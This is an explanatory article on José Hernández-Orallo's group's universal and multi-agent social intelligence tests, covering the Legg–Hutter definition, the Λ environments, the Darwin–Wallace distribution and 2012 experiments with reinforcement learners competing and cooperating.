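# Multi-agent tests of social intelligence by José Hernández-Orallo's group

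## Universal intelligence tests and their lack of other agents

In 2012, Javier Insa-Cabrera, José-Luis Benacloch-Ayuso and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València studied how the presence of other agents changes scores on an intelligence test their group had built for one agent at a time. In this line of research, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, whether a program, a person or an animal. The researchers put several learning programs into the test together. In some runs the programs competed for rewards, and in others they pooled them as a team. The researchers presented the work as *On Measuring Social Intelligence* that December at the Artificial General Intelligence conference in Oxford.

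The group tried this because, a year earlier, people and a simple learning program had scored about the same on its single-agent test. In a February 2012 preprint, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) offered one possible explanation: the test hardly ever contained other agents, so it rarely measured social intelligence, by which they mean the ability to perform well among other agents. The lack of other agents in a test meant for every kind of agent stems from the definition of intelligence the test is based on.

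### Intelligence as performance over all environments

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The environment is the set of rules that turns actions into the next observations and rewards.

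Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give an example in which a chimpanzee has three buttons and a ball appears at random in one of three cells. The chimpanzee gets a banana if it presses the button that matches the ball's cell. Once it works out the rule, it can get a banana every time, rather than the one time in three it would get by always pressing the first button. The rewards make instructions unnecessary, so an examiner can set the same exercise for an ape, a person or a program.

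Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this loop into a definition. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect to collect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its description on a chosen reference machine. $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

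The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so objects with more pattern have lower complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it in a loop. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine, on which the programs run, changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a large object but can matter a lot for a small environment.

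The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Under this weighting, an agent that prefers the simple hypothesis scores higher on average, and narrow skill counts for little. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions paid off after which observations. This is because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest.

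Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for some object would require running all the shorter programs to see what they print. Some of those never halt, and no general procedure can identify which ones. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments, with an endless session in each.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that randomly sampling environments and shortening the sessions is not enough on its own. Under the Legg–Hutter weights, the sixteen or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the total, so most of the score would come from trivial exercises. Starting with complex environments does not fully solve the problem, because a long description does not guarantee a hard exercise. They describe an environment whose difficult part can be reached only through one particular sequence of $n$ two-way choices. An agent acting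 at random will reach that part once in $2^n$ attempts on average, and the environment will look easy the rest of the time.

Their alternative was an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment for a rough score, and which gives a more accurate score the longer it runs. They also wanted the test to be universal, meaning that it would apply to agents of any kind, speed or level of ability. To make such a test, they had to change the definition in several ways.

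They replaced $K$ with a computable variant, the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of the program's longest response time over a limited number of steps. They also made sessions finite and scored each one by its average reward per step.

They also restricted the environments to those in which actions never stop mattering, a property they call reward-sensitivity. From any point the agent can reach, there must be at least two sequences of actions, within a set number of steps, that lead to different total rewards. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, such as going through a wrong door and never getting back, as long as there is something left to gain or lose on the other side. Ordinary draughts violates the condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does, though giving more points for losing slowly could fix this.

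The environments must also be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random scores zero on average. If all rewards were positive, a fast and stupid agent could build up a large total just by acting often. One example of a balanced environment is a variant of the button game in which a white ball marks the button worth +1 and a black ball the button worth −1. The balls appear in one of four arrangements, all equally likely. A robot that always presses the first button averages +1/2, because the white ball is there half the time and the black ball never is. Always pressing the second button averages −1/4, as does always pressing the third. A robot that picks at random averages the mean of the three, which is zero, so any score above zero is better than chance.

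Difficulty then adapts to the examinee. The test starts at complexity 1 with a time slot of a microsecond, since nobody knows in advance how clever or how fast the agent is. After each exercise the complexity level $\xi$ changes according to the average reward $r$:

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \frac{\xi \cdot r}{2}$$

An agent at level 8 that averages a reward of 0.5 moves up to level 10, and one that averages −0.5 drops to level 6. The time slot grows by half after every exercise regardless of the result, so it reaches about a second after 34 exercises. No environment appears twice. The final score is the average reward over all exercises. This blocks one way to cheat, which is to fail on purpose to get back to easy levels, because a bigger drop requires more negative rewards, and those count toward the score.

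### The Λ environments

These properties describe what the environments should be like, but they don't provide any actual environments. *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (Hernandez-Orallo, 2010) provides a family of them, called Λ. A Λ environment is a set of cells joined by arrows, each representing an action that moves an agent from one cell to another. Every cell can be reached from every other, and one action always leaves the agent where it is. The design avoids an ordinary two-dimensional grid because people and many animals have a built-in sense of direction that would help them there, and a programmer could give software the same advantage.

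Two built-in agents, Good and Evil, generate the rewards. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits and Evil leaves a negative one. Both move by the same rule and differ only in the sign of their rewards, and this symmetry keeps the environment balanced. They cannot occupy the same cell. When any agent enters a cell, it collects the reward there and the reward disappears. An uncollected reward loses half its value at each step.

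Suppose Good leaves a reward of +1 in a cell and moves on.

- After one step, with no visitor, the reward is worth 0.5.
- After two steps it is worth 0.25. If the examinee enters at this point, it collects 0.25 and the cell drops to zero.
- After three steps the cell still holds nothing, and it will stay that way until Good or Evil returns.

With these numbers, an agent that stays one step behind Good earns 0.5 per step, and an agent that stays one step behind Evil loses 0.5 per step. The examinee isn't told which agent is which. To do well, it has to work out which agent leaves the positive rewards, where that agent will go next, and which actions lead there.

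The research belonged to a project called ANYNT, short for "anytime universal intelligence". According to its page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the project ran from September 2009 to December 2011 with Spanish government funding, and brought the València group together with researchers at Monash University in Australia and the Universidad Complutense in Madrid. Its prototype test, Λone, was much simpler than the theory. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes a test that did not adapt to the examinee and in which uncollected rewards vanished at the next step instead of halving. The agents Good and Evil each repeated a fixed list of moves without reacting to anything.

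### People and Q-learning in the same test

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave this prototype to 20 PhD students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each person did seven exercises, in spaces that grew from three cells to nine. Each exercise lasted from 20 to 80 steps, and the researchers expected all 350 steps to take around 20 minutes. The screen showed cells as coloured squares and rewards as arrows in green or red circles. Good and Evil had neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil.

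The study also tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a table estimating the future reward of every action in every situation it has encountered, and updates the relevant entry after each step. The algorithm did the same 20 sets of exercises as the people, with the same information in a format it could process.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the maximum is 1. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.506$), and neither was the effect of the number of cells. The sample was only twenty people, so this does not establish that the two are equal. But the result is awkward for a test of general intelligence, particularly as the researchers "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent".

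The scores reflected differences in difficulty between exercises. The researchers compressed the movement patterns of Good and Evil and used the compressed length as a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Longer compressed patterns went with lower rewards for both people (a correlation of −0.257) and Q-learning (−0.444). But the test failed to separate these two examinees, which nearly everyone would place far apart.

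Some of the reasons are mundane, and most favoured the program. The researchers had tuned Q-learning's two main settings beforehand, trying 400 combinations on random environments of varying size and complexity. The exercises had no noise, and Good and Evil moved in fixed cycles, so the number of possible situations stayed small enough for a table to handle. Each exercise also started afresh, so people had little chance to apply what they had learned in earlier ones, which they should do much better than Q-learning. Longer sessions could have increased Q-learning's lead, because it needs many steps to settle on good estimates, and might not have helped people, some of whom already found the most complex patterns very difficult.

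The authors put more weight on a deeper problem, how to choose the distribution of environments. A distribution that favours short programs mostly produces simple patterns, and they concluded that a better one would give more room to accumulated knowledge, reactive environments and social abilities. Two years later, in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) held that the prototype might still be universal, in that anyone can take it, but that it "does not measure intelligence properly". Similarly, in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe had written a very small program that scored respectably on many human IQ tests.

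The 2011 experiment could not separate these explanations because it never varied the noise, the carry-over between exercises or the presence of other agents. The lack of other agents still has the most theoretical support. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had written in 2010 that the probability of a randomly generated environment containing intelligent beings is "almost zero". They considered this a serious omission because animals evolved among competitors and partners, and other living things make up much of the complexity any animal faces. They also cited a study by Herrmann and colleagues in which children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but the children did far better on social ones. If people's advantage lies mainly in solving social problems, a test without other agents would miss it.

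The full version of the Λ class allows any number of extra agents with any behaviour a program can produce, including agents capable of competing or cooperating. But those capable agents need long programs. If the test designer draws agents from the same distribution as everything else, an agent whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's is about $10^{30}$ times less likely to appear. The designer would have to include capable agents deliberately or draw them from a different distribution. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) proposed one, which they called the Darwin–Wallace distribution, in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*.

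## Theory: which other agents to include, and what the test then measures

Adding other agents to an intelligence test makes its difficulty depend on how able those agents are. Chess has the same rules against a beginner as against a grandmaster, but beating the grandmaster takes much more skill. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues noted in their 2012 preprint that this creates a circular problem, because an examiner has to know how intelligent the other agents are to know how hard the test is, but the test is meant to measure agents' intelligence.

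Tests of human social intelligence mostly avoid the problem of choosing which other agents to include, because they use other people. A universal test has no default set of agents. An agent that does well among bacteria or sea sponges, the preprint's examples, hasn't shown much social intelligence in the ordinary sense. Choosing opponents at random would let an examiner compare two agents, but it would not produce a scale for all agents.

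### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to replace this circularity with a series of steps. Their Darwin–Wallace distribution is named after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection. The process starts with agents whose intelligence nobody has measured, and those that earn high rewards become more common over time.

1. Every environment $\mu$ gets the starting probability $p_E(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, and every agent $\pi$ gets $p_A(\pi) = 2^{-K(\pi)}$, where $K$ is again Kolmogorov complexity. Short programs therefore dominate at first.
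2. The probability of an environment with $m$ particular agents in it is the product of these probabilities:

$$p_S(\mu, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) = p_E(\mu) \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_A(\pi_j)$$

3. The agents interact, and each builds up an average reward $R$ between −1 and 1.
4. Each agent dies with probability $d(R) = \delta(1-R)/2 + \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small constants. An agent with the best possible average dies with probability $\varepsilon$, and one with the worst dies with probability $\delta + \varepsilon$.
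5. New agents take the places of the dead ones. This changes how likely each kind of agent is to appear, and the updated probabilities replace $p_A$ in the product.
6. With a small fixed probability, a new environment drawn from $p_E$ replaces the current one, while the agents stay.

Changing the environment favours agents that adapt over agents that happen to suit one environment. All agents have the same possible actions and observations, so selection acts only on behaviour. Agents do not reproduce, inherit or mutate, and new behaviour comes only from newly drawn agents. The 2011 paper applies the death rule after every step. The 2012 preprint lets the agents interact for several steps first and calls each round a generation.

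An example with invented numbers shows how slowly this can work. Suppose only two agents are possible, a simple one with a 3-bit program and a more capable one with a 10-bit program. Their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/1024, so the more capable agent makes up 1/129 of the population, or about 0.8%. In each generation, the simple agent dies with probability 0.9 and the more capable one with probability 0.1.

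- After the deaths, surviving simple agents hold 9.9% of all places and surviving abler agents hold 0.7%.
- The other 89.4% of places are empty. Newcomers drawn from the starting distribution fill them, and abler newcomers take another 0.7% of all places.
- The abler agent's share is now about 1.4%.

These death rates favor the more capable agent. They correspond to $\delta = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ when the simple agent earns the lowest possible average reward and the more capable agent earns the highest.

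The abler agent's share then depends on whether later newcomers are drawn from the starting distribution or the updated one, and the 2011 paper allows either. With the starting distribution, simple agents keep arriving and the abler agent's share never exceeds about 6.6%. With the previous generation's distribution, which the 2012 preprint uses, the share grows by a factor of up to 1.8 each generation and passes half in the eighth. If the abler agent's program were 100 bits longer than the simple one's, instead of 7, its share would take nearly 120 generations to reach half.

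Nobody can compute $K$, so nobody can run the full process. The authors suggested approximating it by artificial selection. An examiner would put existing programs into a multi-agent test, keep the best scorers, and use them as the other agents in the next, harder level. An able agent might do badly among weak ones and drop out early, but the authors said it could enter again at a higher level. They left open whether the resulting tests would measure intelligence well, and said that answering this would require theoretical or empirical results.

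### A definition that depends on the population

Three years later, in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) left the choice of agents open and made it an explicit part of the definition. In their framework, an environment has places for agents, and a line-up is the ordered list of agents that fill them. Places belong to the same team if their occupants always receive the same reward. Noughts and crosses, for example, has two places and two teams of one.

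The social intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, i,\, l} w_M(\mu)\, w_L(l)\, w_S(i,\mu)\, R_i(\mu[l \leftarrow \pi])$$

The sum covers every environment $\mu$ in a chosen set and every place $i$ in that environment. The examiner puts $\pi$ in place $i$ and fills the remaining places with each possible line-up $l$ of agents from a chosen population. $R_i$ is $\pi$'s expected average reward in that place. The three $w$ terms weight the environment, the place and the other agents. If every environment has only one place, there are no other agents to choose, and the sum becomes a weighted sum over environments like Legg and Hutter's.

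The definition counts only performance. A generous and outgoing agent that earns little has low social intelligence in this sense, however sociable it is.

The game of matching pennies shows how much the population matters. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player gets +1 and the second −1, and if they differ, the rewards are reversed. If the first player always shows heads, and half the possible opponents always show heads and half always show tails, its expected score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$. If 90% of the opponents show heads instead, the same player scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. In the second player's role it would score −0.8 against that population, so an examiner who weights both roles equally gets 0 again.

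The population can also change which of two agents scores higher. A first player that copies its opponent's previous coin scores almost 1 against either of those populations, which is more than "always heads" scores. Against opponents that alternate between heads and tails, copying scores about −1 and "always heads" scores 0.

### What makes a test social

An environment can contain several agents without being social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give the example of two agents in two separate, identical mazes. The examiner could give both agents the average of their rewards, as if they were a team, or adjust the rewards to sum to zero, as if they were rivals. The rewards are then closely linked, but neither agent can block, help or even see the other.

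To identify such cases, the 2014 paper defines a set of properties that an examiner can calculate for a given game, population and group of examinees:

- Action dependency is the degree to which an examinee's actions change when the other agents change.
- Reward dependency is the same for its expected reward. A separate measure, the correlation between the rewards in different places, runs from −1 for pure competition to 1 for pure cooperation.
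- Anticipation benefit is the gain from facing agents whose behaviour an examinee could predict. For opponents, it is half the difference between the examinee's average reward against a given opponent and its average reward against a random one. For teammates, the calculation compares how well two agents do together with how well each does beside a random partner.
- Discrimination is the degree to which different examinees get different scores.
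- Consistent ranking means that results do not run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

In the linked mazes, reward dependency can be high. An agent that doesn't learn from its rewards takes the same steps whoever is in the other maze, so its action dependency is zero and the example fails as a social test. The case is less clear for a learning agent, because its partner's success changes its reward, which may change what it does next. Its action dependency could then be above zero even though nothing social has happened.

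Anticipation benefit has a similar weakness, and the authors call it an approximation. In matching pennies, every player averages 0 against a random opponent, and the best possible average is 1, so the benefit can be at most $(1 - 0)/2 = 1/2$. A first player that always shows heads reaches this maximum without predicting anything if its opponent always shows heads too.

### Matching pennies and four other games

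Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo calculated the range of each property for matching pennies. The correlation between the two players' rewards is always −1, so the game is purely competitive. Anticipation benefit runs from −1/2 to 1/2, so predicting the opponent well raises a player's reward and predicting it badly lowers it. Players cannot cooperate with teammates because each team has one member. But the game is quick, and a few dozen rounds are often enough for a good estimate.

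They concluded that matching pennies is too narrow to be the only test of social intelligence. A program that plays nothing else might outscore people. Intelligent opponents are also supposed to make the test harder, but an agent that shows heads or tails at random averages 0 against every opponent, however intelligent.

None of the other four games passed either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects chooses whether to blame the other, and their choices determine whether their rewards rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. The group liked this flexibility, but the game has no teams, and some simple opponents can hold any examinee to poor rewards. Their version of predator–prey has three predators chasing one prey on a small grid for six steps. It combines competition with teamwork, but predators above a certain level of ability always win, so the game cannot distinguish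 between them. The group judged the video game Pac-Man to have the same limit. RoboCup Soccer, a football competition for robots, suits a wide range of skill, but it also tests whether a robot can judge where a ball will go. The group calculated the properties of the first three games and estimated those of Pac-Man and RoboCup Soccer informally.

In all five games, action dependency and reward dependency fall to zero if every other agent behaves identically, because swapping one for another changes nothing. A well-chosen population helps more in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the right population guarantees that every examinee's expected reward depends on whom it meets, but no population can guarantee this in matching pennies.

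The authors used these failures to list requirements for a better environment. It should have at least two teams with at least two agents each, varied spaces, and no easy equilibrium, meaning no stable pattern of play that all intelligent agents would settle into. Agents should also be able to affect which actions others can take, which rarely happens in the five games. For the population, the authors suggested starting with agents that are not too clever and moving to more capable ones as the examinee's level becomes clearer, in the spirit of the Darwin–Wallace distribution. Testers can thus use the properties to identify a bad population, but not to construct a good one.

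### Validity and reliability

*Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) separates two questions about any such test. One is validity, or whether the definition behind the test captures social intelligence. The definition can be too narrow, as when one maze or one small group of opponents allows a specialised program to excel, or too broad, so that the score includes other abilities, as with the robots and the ball. The group's own Λ environments have the second problem. Agents move around in them, so scores partly reflect spatial ability, and the 2014 paper describes subtracting that part as very difficult.

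Reliability concerns how close a test comes to the value it is meant to estimate. If $\Upsilon$ is an agent's true score under the definition and $\hat{\Upsilon}$ is its score on one run of a finite test, the test error is the average squared difference over many runs:

$$TE = \text{Mean}\big((\hat{\Upsilon} - \Upsilon)^2\big)$$

This error consists of variance, which is the scatter between runs, and bias, which is a constant error in one direction. Adding more exercises reduces the variance, but it doesn't reduce the bias if they are of the same kind.

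The "always heads" player has a true score of 0.8 when 90% of opponents show heads. If an examiner draws ten opponents at random from that population and averages the results, the typical error is about 0.19, and with a hundred opponents it falls to 0.06. But if the examiner draws heads and tails players equally often and takes a plain average, the result approaches 0 instead of 0.8, and playing more games doesn't correct this.

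In practice nobody knows the true score in most environments. The group suggested estimating it from a very large sample and comparing shorter tests with that estimate. A longer test is more reliable but takes more time, so they defined efficiency as reliability divided by the time a test takes.

### Alexander's simulated opponents

All of this requires the examiner to find capable agents, and such agents have long programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had raised this difficulty for environments drawn at random in tests of universal intelligence. In *Extended subdomains: a solution to a problem of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe*, Samuel Alexander (2022) argued that it applies more generally, to any benchmark made of simple test cases or of cases generated by a simple procedure.

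In one of his examples, which doesn't involve rewards, an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) could have to predict how another, intelligent classifier would label each picture. The task is arguably social because it requires anticipating another agent's behavior. But its description has to include the whole of the other classifier, so a simple benchmark would never contain it.

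Alexander also doubted that multi-agent environments solve the problem. Drawing the other agents at random brings back the original difficulty, and building a process that reliably produces intelligent ones seems nearly as hard as building artificial general intelligence. An examiner can use capable existing programs, but the test then depends on which programs are chosen. In Alexander's example, an opponent made from a huge neural network biases the test towards neural networks.

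His remedy is to allow a test case to simulate the agent taking it. The test can compute at any point what that agent would do in a given situation, so it can use a copy of the agent as an opponent or partner. The description "play Super Breakout with this particular partner" has to include the partner's entire program, while "play Super Breakout with a copy of yourself" is about as short as a description of the game alone.

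Alexander proved a general version of this. For any procedure $F$ that builds a test case $F(a)$ from an agent $a$, there is a single extended test case $F^*$, about as complex as $F$ itself, on which every agent $a$ performs exactly as it would on $F(a)$. The proof is short because $F^*$ can simply run $F$ on whichever agent is taking the test. The proof assumes only that performance depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written.

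Alexander argued that playing against one's own copy can still be social, because an agent's behaviour depends on its training, so a copy with different training can act like a different individual. He gave the code for a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the copy trains twice after every move while the examinee trains once. The code is about a page long and doesn't need to include an intelligent opponent, because the examinee's copy serves as one. He also imagined communities made of copies with different histories.

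Using versions of the examinee as its opponents solves the problem of description length. If the examinee is capable, tests with capable opponents become short enough to carry real weight in a benchmark. But each examinee now faces a different opponent, which makes scores hard to compare. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every agent has an expected score of zero against an exact copy of itself, so the test cannot distinguish between agents. Giving the copy extra training can break the tie, but it can also put a good learner below an agent that never learns. An agent that always plays paper will draw every round with its copy and score 0, while a good learner may lose to a copy that learns faster. A large set of varied tests would make such cases matter less. It would still show only how agents deal with versions of themselves, whereas the 2014 definition concerns performance among whatever population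 the examiner chooses.

Alexander wrote that his theorem "at least partly solves" the general problem. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, used the same kind of environment to study self-reflection. Alexander also noted that nobody yet knew how to identify the environments that are specifically social. The method also requires a working copy of the examinee. Anyone who has a program's source code can make one, but no examiner can copy the lifetime of experience that a person's or an ape's actions depend on. The method therefore works for software but doesn't meet the group's aim of one test for every kind of agent.

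## Experiment: learning agents competing and cooperating

For its 2012 experiments, the group took a simpler approach and filled its own test with existing programs. In *On Measuring Social Intelligence*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo wanted to find out whether adding any agents makes an environment harder, or only adding intelligent ones. If unintelligent agents are enough to lower a score sharply, a low score is poor evidence of how an agent copes with intelligent ones.

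### The agents and their environments

Each environment had nine cells with randomly chosen connections. Good and Evil again repeated a fixed list of moves, which averaged about 100 moves in length. Unlike in the test people took a year earlier, uncollected rewards were repeatedly halved, as in the full Λ class, and Good and Evil did not enter cells occupied by other agents. The ordinary agents could share cells with each other. The researchers ran every scenario in 100 environments and scored each agent by its average reward per step.

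Three of the ordinary agents were learning programs. One was Q-learning, which had also taken the 2011 test. If $Q(s,a)$ is the entry in its table for action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning a description of which agents are in which cells, the correction after each step is:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that uses the action the agent actually takes next, $a'$, instead of the best one available. QV-learning keeps a second table with one value for each situation, which it uses in its corrections.

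*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) had earlier tested Q-learning in a single-agent setting, with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.35. Each visit therefore moved a Q-table entry 5% of the way to its target, so an entry needed about 14 visits to get halfway. For the 2012 experiments, the researchers tuned all three learners on the single-agent version of the test, running 1,000 sessions for each setting they tried, and kept the chosen settings when they added other agents.

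The fourth agent chose its actions at random.

### How the agents shared rewards

In the competitive scenarios, agents that met in a cell split its reward equally, so two agents in a cell worth 0.5 got 0.25 each. Otherwise every agent kept what it collected.

For cooperation, the researchers gave every agent the average of all the rewards. If four agents collected 0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0 in one step, each received 0.0625. The last scenario combined the two rules. Two teams competed for the rewards in the cells, and each agent received its team's average.

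Agents that pool their rewards all receive the same amount, yet the researchers reported a separate score for each of them. Each score is presumably what that agent collected before pooling.

### Results by scenario

| Agents present | Rewards | Steps | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Own | 10,000 | Learners approach 0.5, random agent 0 |
| Three learners and the random agent | Competing | 10,000 | Learners below 0.02, random agent below 0 |
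| Three learners | Competing | 100,000 | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2, QV-learning about 0.1 |
| Three learners and the random agent | Pooled | 10,000 | Lower on average than when competing |
| Three learners | Pooled | 100,000 | Slightly higher than when competing |
| Two Q-learning agents against two SARSA agents | Pooled within each team | 100,000 | Better member of each team about 0.1, its partner near 0 |

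Even when alone, the learners needed nearly all of the 10,000 steps to get close to 0.5. One likely reason is that their tables did not record how far Good had got through its list of moves. Good can pass through the same cell at several points in the list and leave it in a different direction each time.

With three other agents present, the learning agents' scores fell almost to zero. The random agent scored below chance because the others took most of the positive rewards and left it the negative ones.

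Pooling the rewards affected the three learners differently. SARSA gained most when the random agent was absent, followed by Q-learning, while QV-learning coped less well. The researchers thought SARSA might have benefited from taking more states and actions into account.

In the team scenario, the Q-learning team and the SARSA team did about equally well, but within each team one partner scored higher than the other. The researchers wrote that the role of the weaker partner was "not clear", but it may not have had a distinct role. They listed the better result in each team first and the worse one second, apparently for each environment separately. This produces a gap even between equally able partners. If the partners' scores varied independently and roughly normally with a standard deviation of 0.09, sorting them would create an average gap of about 0.1. The partners may have divided the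 work in some environments, but the sorted averages cannot show whether they did.

### The oracle and the follower

The February preprint contains a larger run that the conference paper leaves out. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues added two programs that do not learn, the oracle and the trivial follower. The oracle has access to Good's next position and moves there if that cell is next to its own. Otherwise, it moves to the neighbouring cell that will have the highest reward. The trivial follower moves to Good's cell if it is next to its own. Otherwise, it moves at random while trying to avoid Evil.

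Alone, the oracle did very well and the follower scored slightly above 0.5. When all six agents competed, the oracle and the follower scored less than they had alone but still did well. The three learners did as badly as the random agent.

The researchers rejected the explanation that nobody can compete with an oracle, because the follower picked up almost all the reward that the oracle lost. They then removed both programs, leaving three learners and the random agent. Even without strong opponents, the learners still scored below 0.02.

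Making all six agents cooperate had little effect on the results. The oracle, the follower and the random agent cannot adapt to a new way of sharing rewards, and the learners did as poorly as before.

### Growth of the state table

The researchers' main explanation is that every additional agent multiplies the number of situations in a learner's table. The factor can be calculated by counting positions, assuming that the learner can tell all the agents apart, that Good and Evil never share a cell with anyone, and that a situation does not include the rewards lying in the cells. The last assumption held in the 2011 trial of Q-learning, where the agents could not see the rewards.

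Good can then be in any of nine cells, Evil in any of the other eight, and each ordinary agent in any of the remaining seven. Ordinary agents can share a cell.

- With one ordinary agent there are $9 \times 8 \times 7 = 504$ positions. In 10,000 steps, a learner can visit each of them about 20 times on average.
- With three there are $9 \times 8 \times 7^3 = 24{,}696$, and 100,000 steps allow about four visits to each.
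- With four there are $9 \times 8 \times 7^4 = 172{,}872$. A learner that never saw the same position twice would get through less than 6% of them in 10,000 steps.
- With six there are about 8.5 million.

A learner has to try several actions in each position, so the table is larger still. It doesn't have to fill in the whole table, because many positions will rarely come up, particularly once an agent has started to follow Good. But an entry takes 14 visits to get halfway to its target, which helps explain why the learners did reasonably well alone and poorly in groups of three, and hardly learned at all in groups of four.

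The oracle and the follower have no such table. The follower's rule uses only the contents of the neighbouring cells, so three more agents elsewhere do not affect it.

The researchers also blamed the random agent's noise, since the learners had no way to discover that its position was irrelevant. Their runs do not separate the effect of this noise from the effect of the number of agents. When they removed the random agent, they also made the sessions ten times longer, and removing any agent would have made the table seven times smaller. The team scenario had four learners, no random agent and the longer sessions, and its scores were still low. This suggests that the number of agents lowered the scores, although the reward rule was also different.

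### Rewards blurred by other agents' actions

The same four agents did worse when cooperating than when competing. The researchers' explanation was that a cooperating learner receives the average of everyone's rewards, so it can't easily tell whether its own action was good. Table size can't explain the difference, because the tables were equally large in both cases.

Suppose a learner moves to a cell worth 0.5 while two of the other three agents each collect −0.5 and the third collects nothing. The average is $(0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0)/4 = -0.125$, so the learner gets a negative reward for a good move and lowers its estimate of that action. If the others had all collected nothing, the same move would have earned it 0.125. The effects of the other agents' rewards cancel out over many repetitions, but there are so many positions that the learner rarely encounters the same one again.

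A competing agent can gain by taking a reward that another agent was about to collect, but this adds nothing to the group's total. Pooling also has the advantage of rewarding agents for spreading out, even if some go to second-best cells. That may be why the three learners improved slightly under pooling without the random agent and with 100,000 steps to average out the noise.

### Complexity and scores

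To see whether more complex environments still produced lower scores, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues again used compressed length as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. They compressed the layout of the cells, $S$, together with the list of moves for Good and Evil, $P$, using gzip, a common file-compression method:

$$K_{approx} = LZ(S, P)$$

Gzip shortens text by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones, so regular layouts and patterns get low values. In an example from the 2011 trial, gzip compressed the text describing an eight-cell space and a list of nine moves from 119 characters to 60. The estimate is rough because gzip misses any regularity that isn't a repetition.

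When the three learners were tested without the random agent, their scores still tended to fall as the environment became more complex. This relationship was weaker than in the single-agent test, and was strongest for Q-learning and SARSA when they cooperated. In the simplest environments, these two scored very well even with other agents present. The researchers concluded that difficulty is cumulative, with the complexity of the environment adding to the complexity, performance or noise of the other agents.

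The data are consistent with this idea but don't really test it. $K_{approx}$ leaves out the other agents, and each plot used the same line-up of agents in every environment. A proper test would keep the environments fixed and vary the agents. $K_{approx}$ also measures difficulty for only some agents. In the 2011 trial, Q-learning's scores fell as complexity rose, while the scores of the oracle and the follower barely changed.

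### Limited rewards and lost balance

Agents may score lower in company because they share a limited reward, even if the task is no harder. Good leaves one positive reward per step, and the first visit to the cell uses it up. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues noted in the preprint that the total reward is bounded, so if one of six agents averages more than 1/6 (about 0.167), less is left for the other five.

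The three competing learners scored about 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5, which is about what one learner scored alone. Competition therefore reduced the total little or not at all, but the three learners took up to ten times as many steps to reach it. An examiner who looked only at individual scores would see a drop of more than half.

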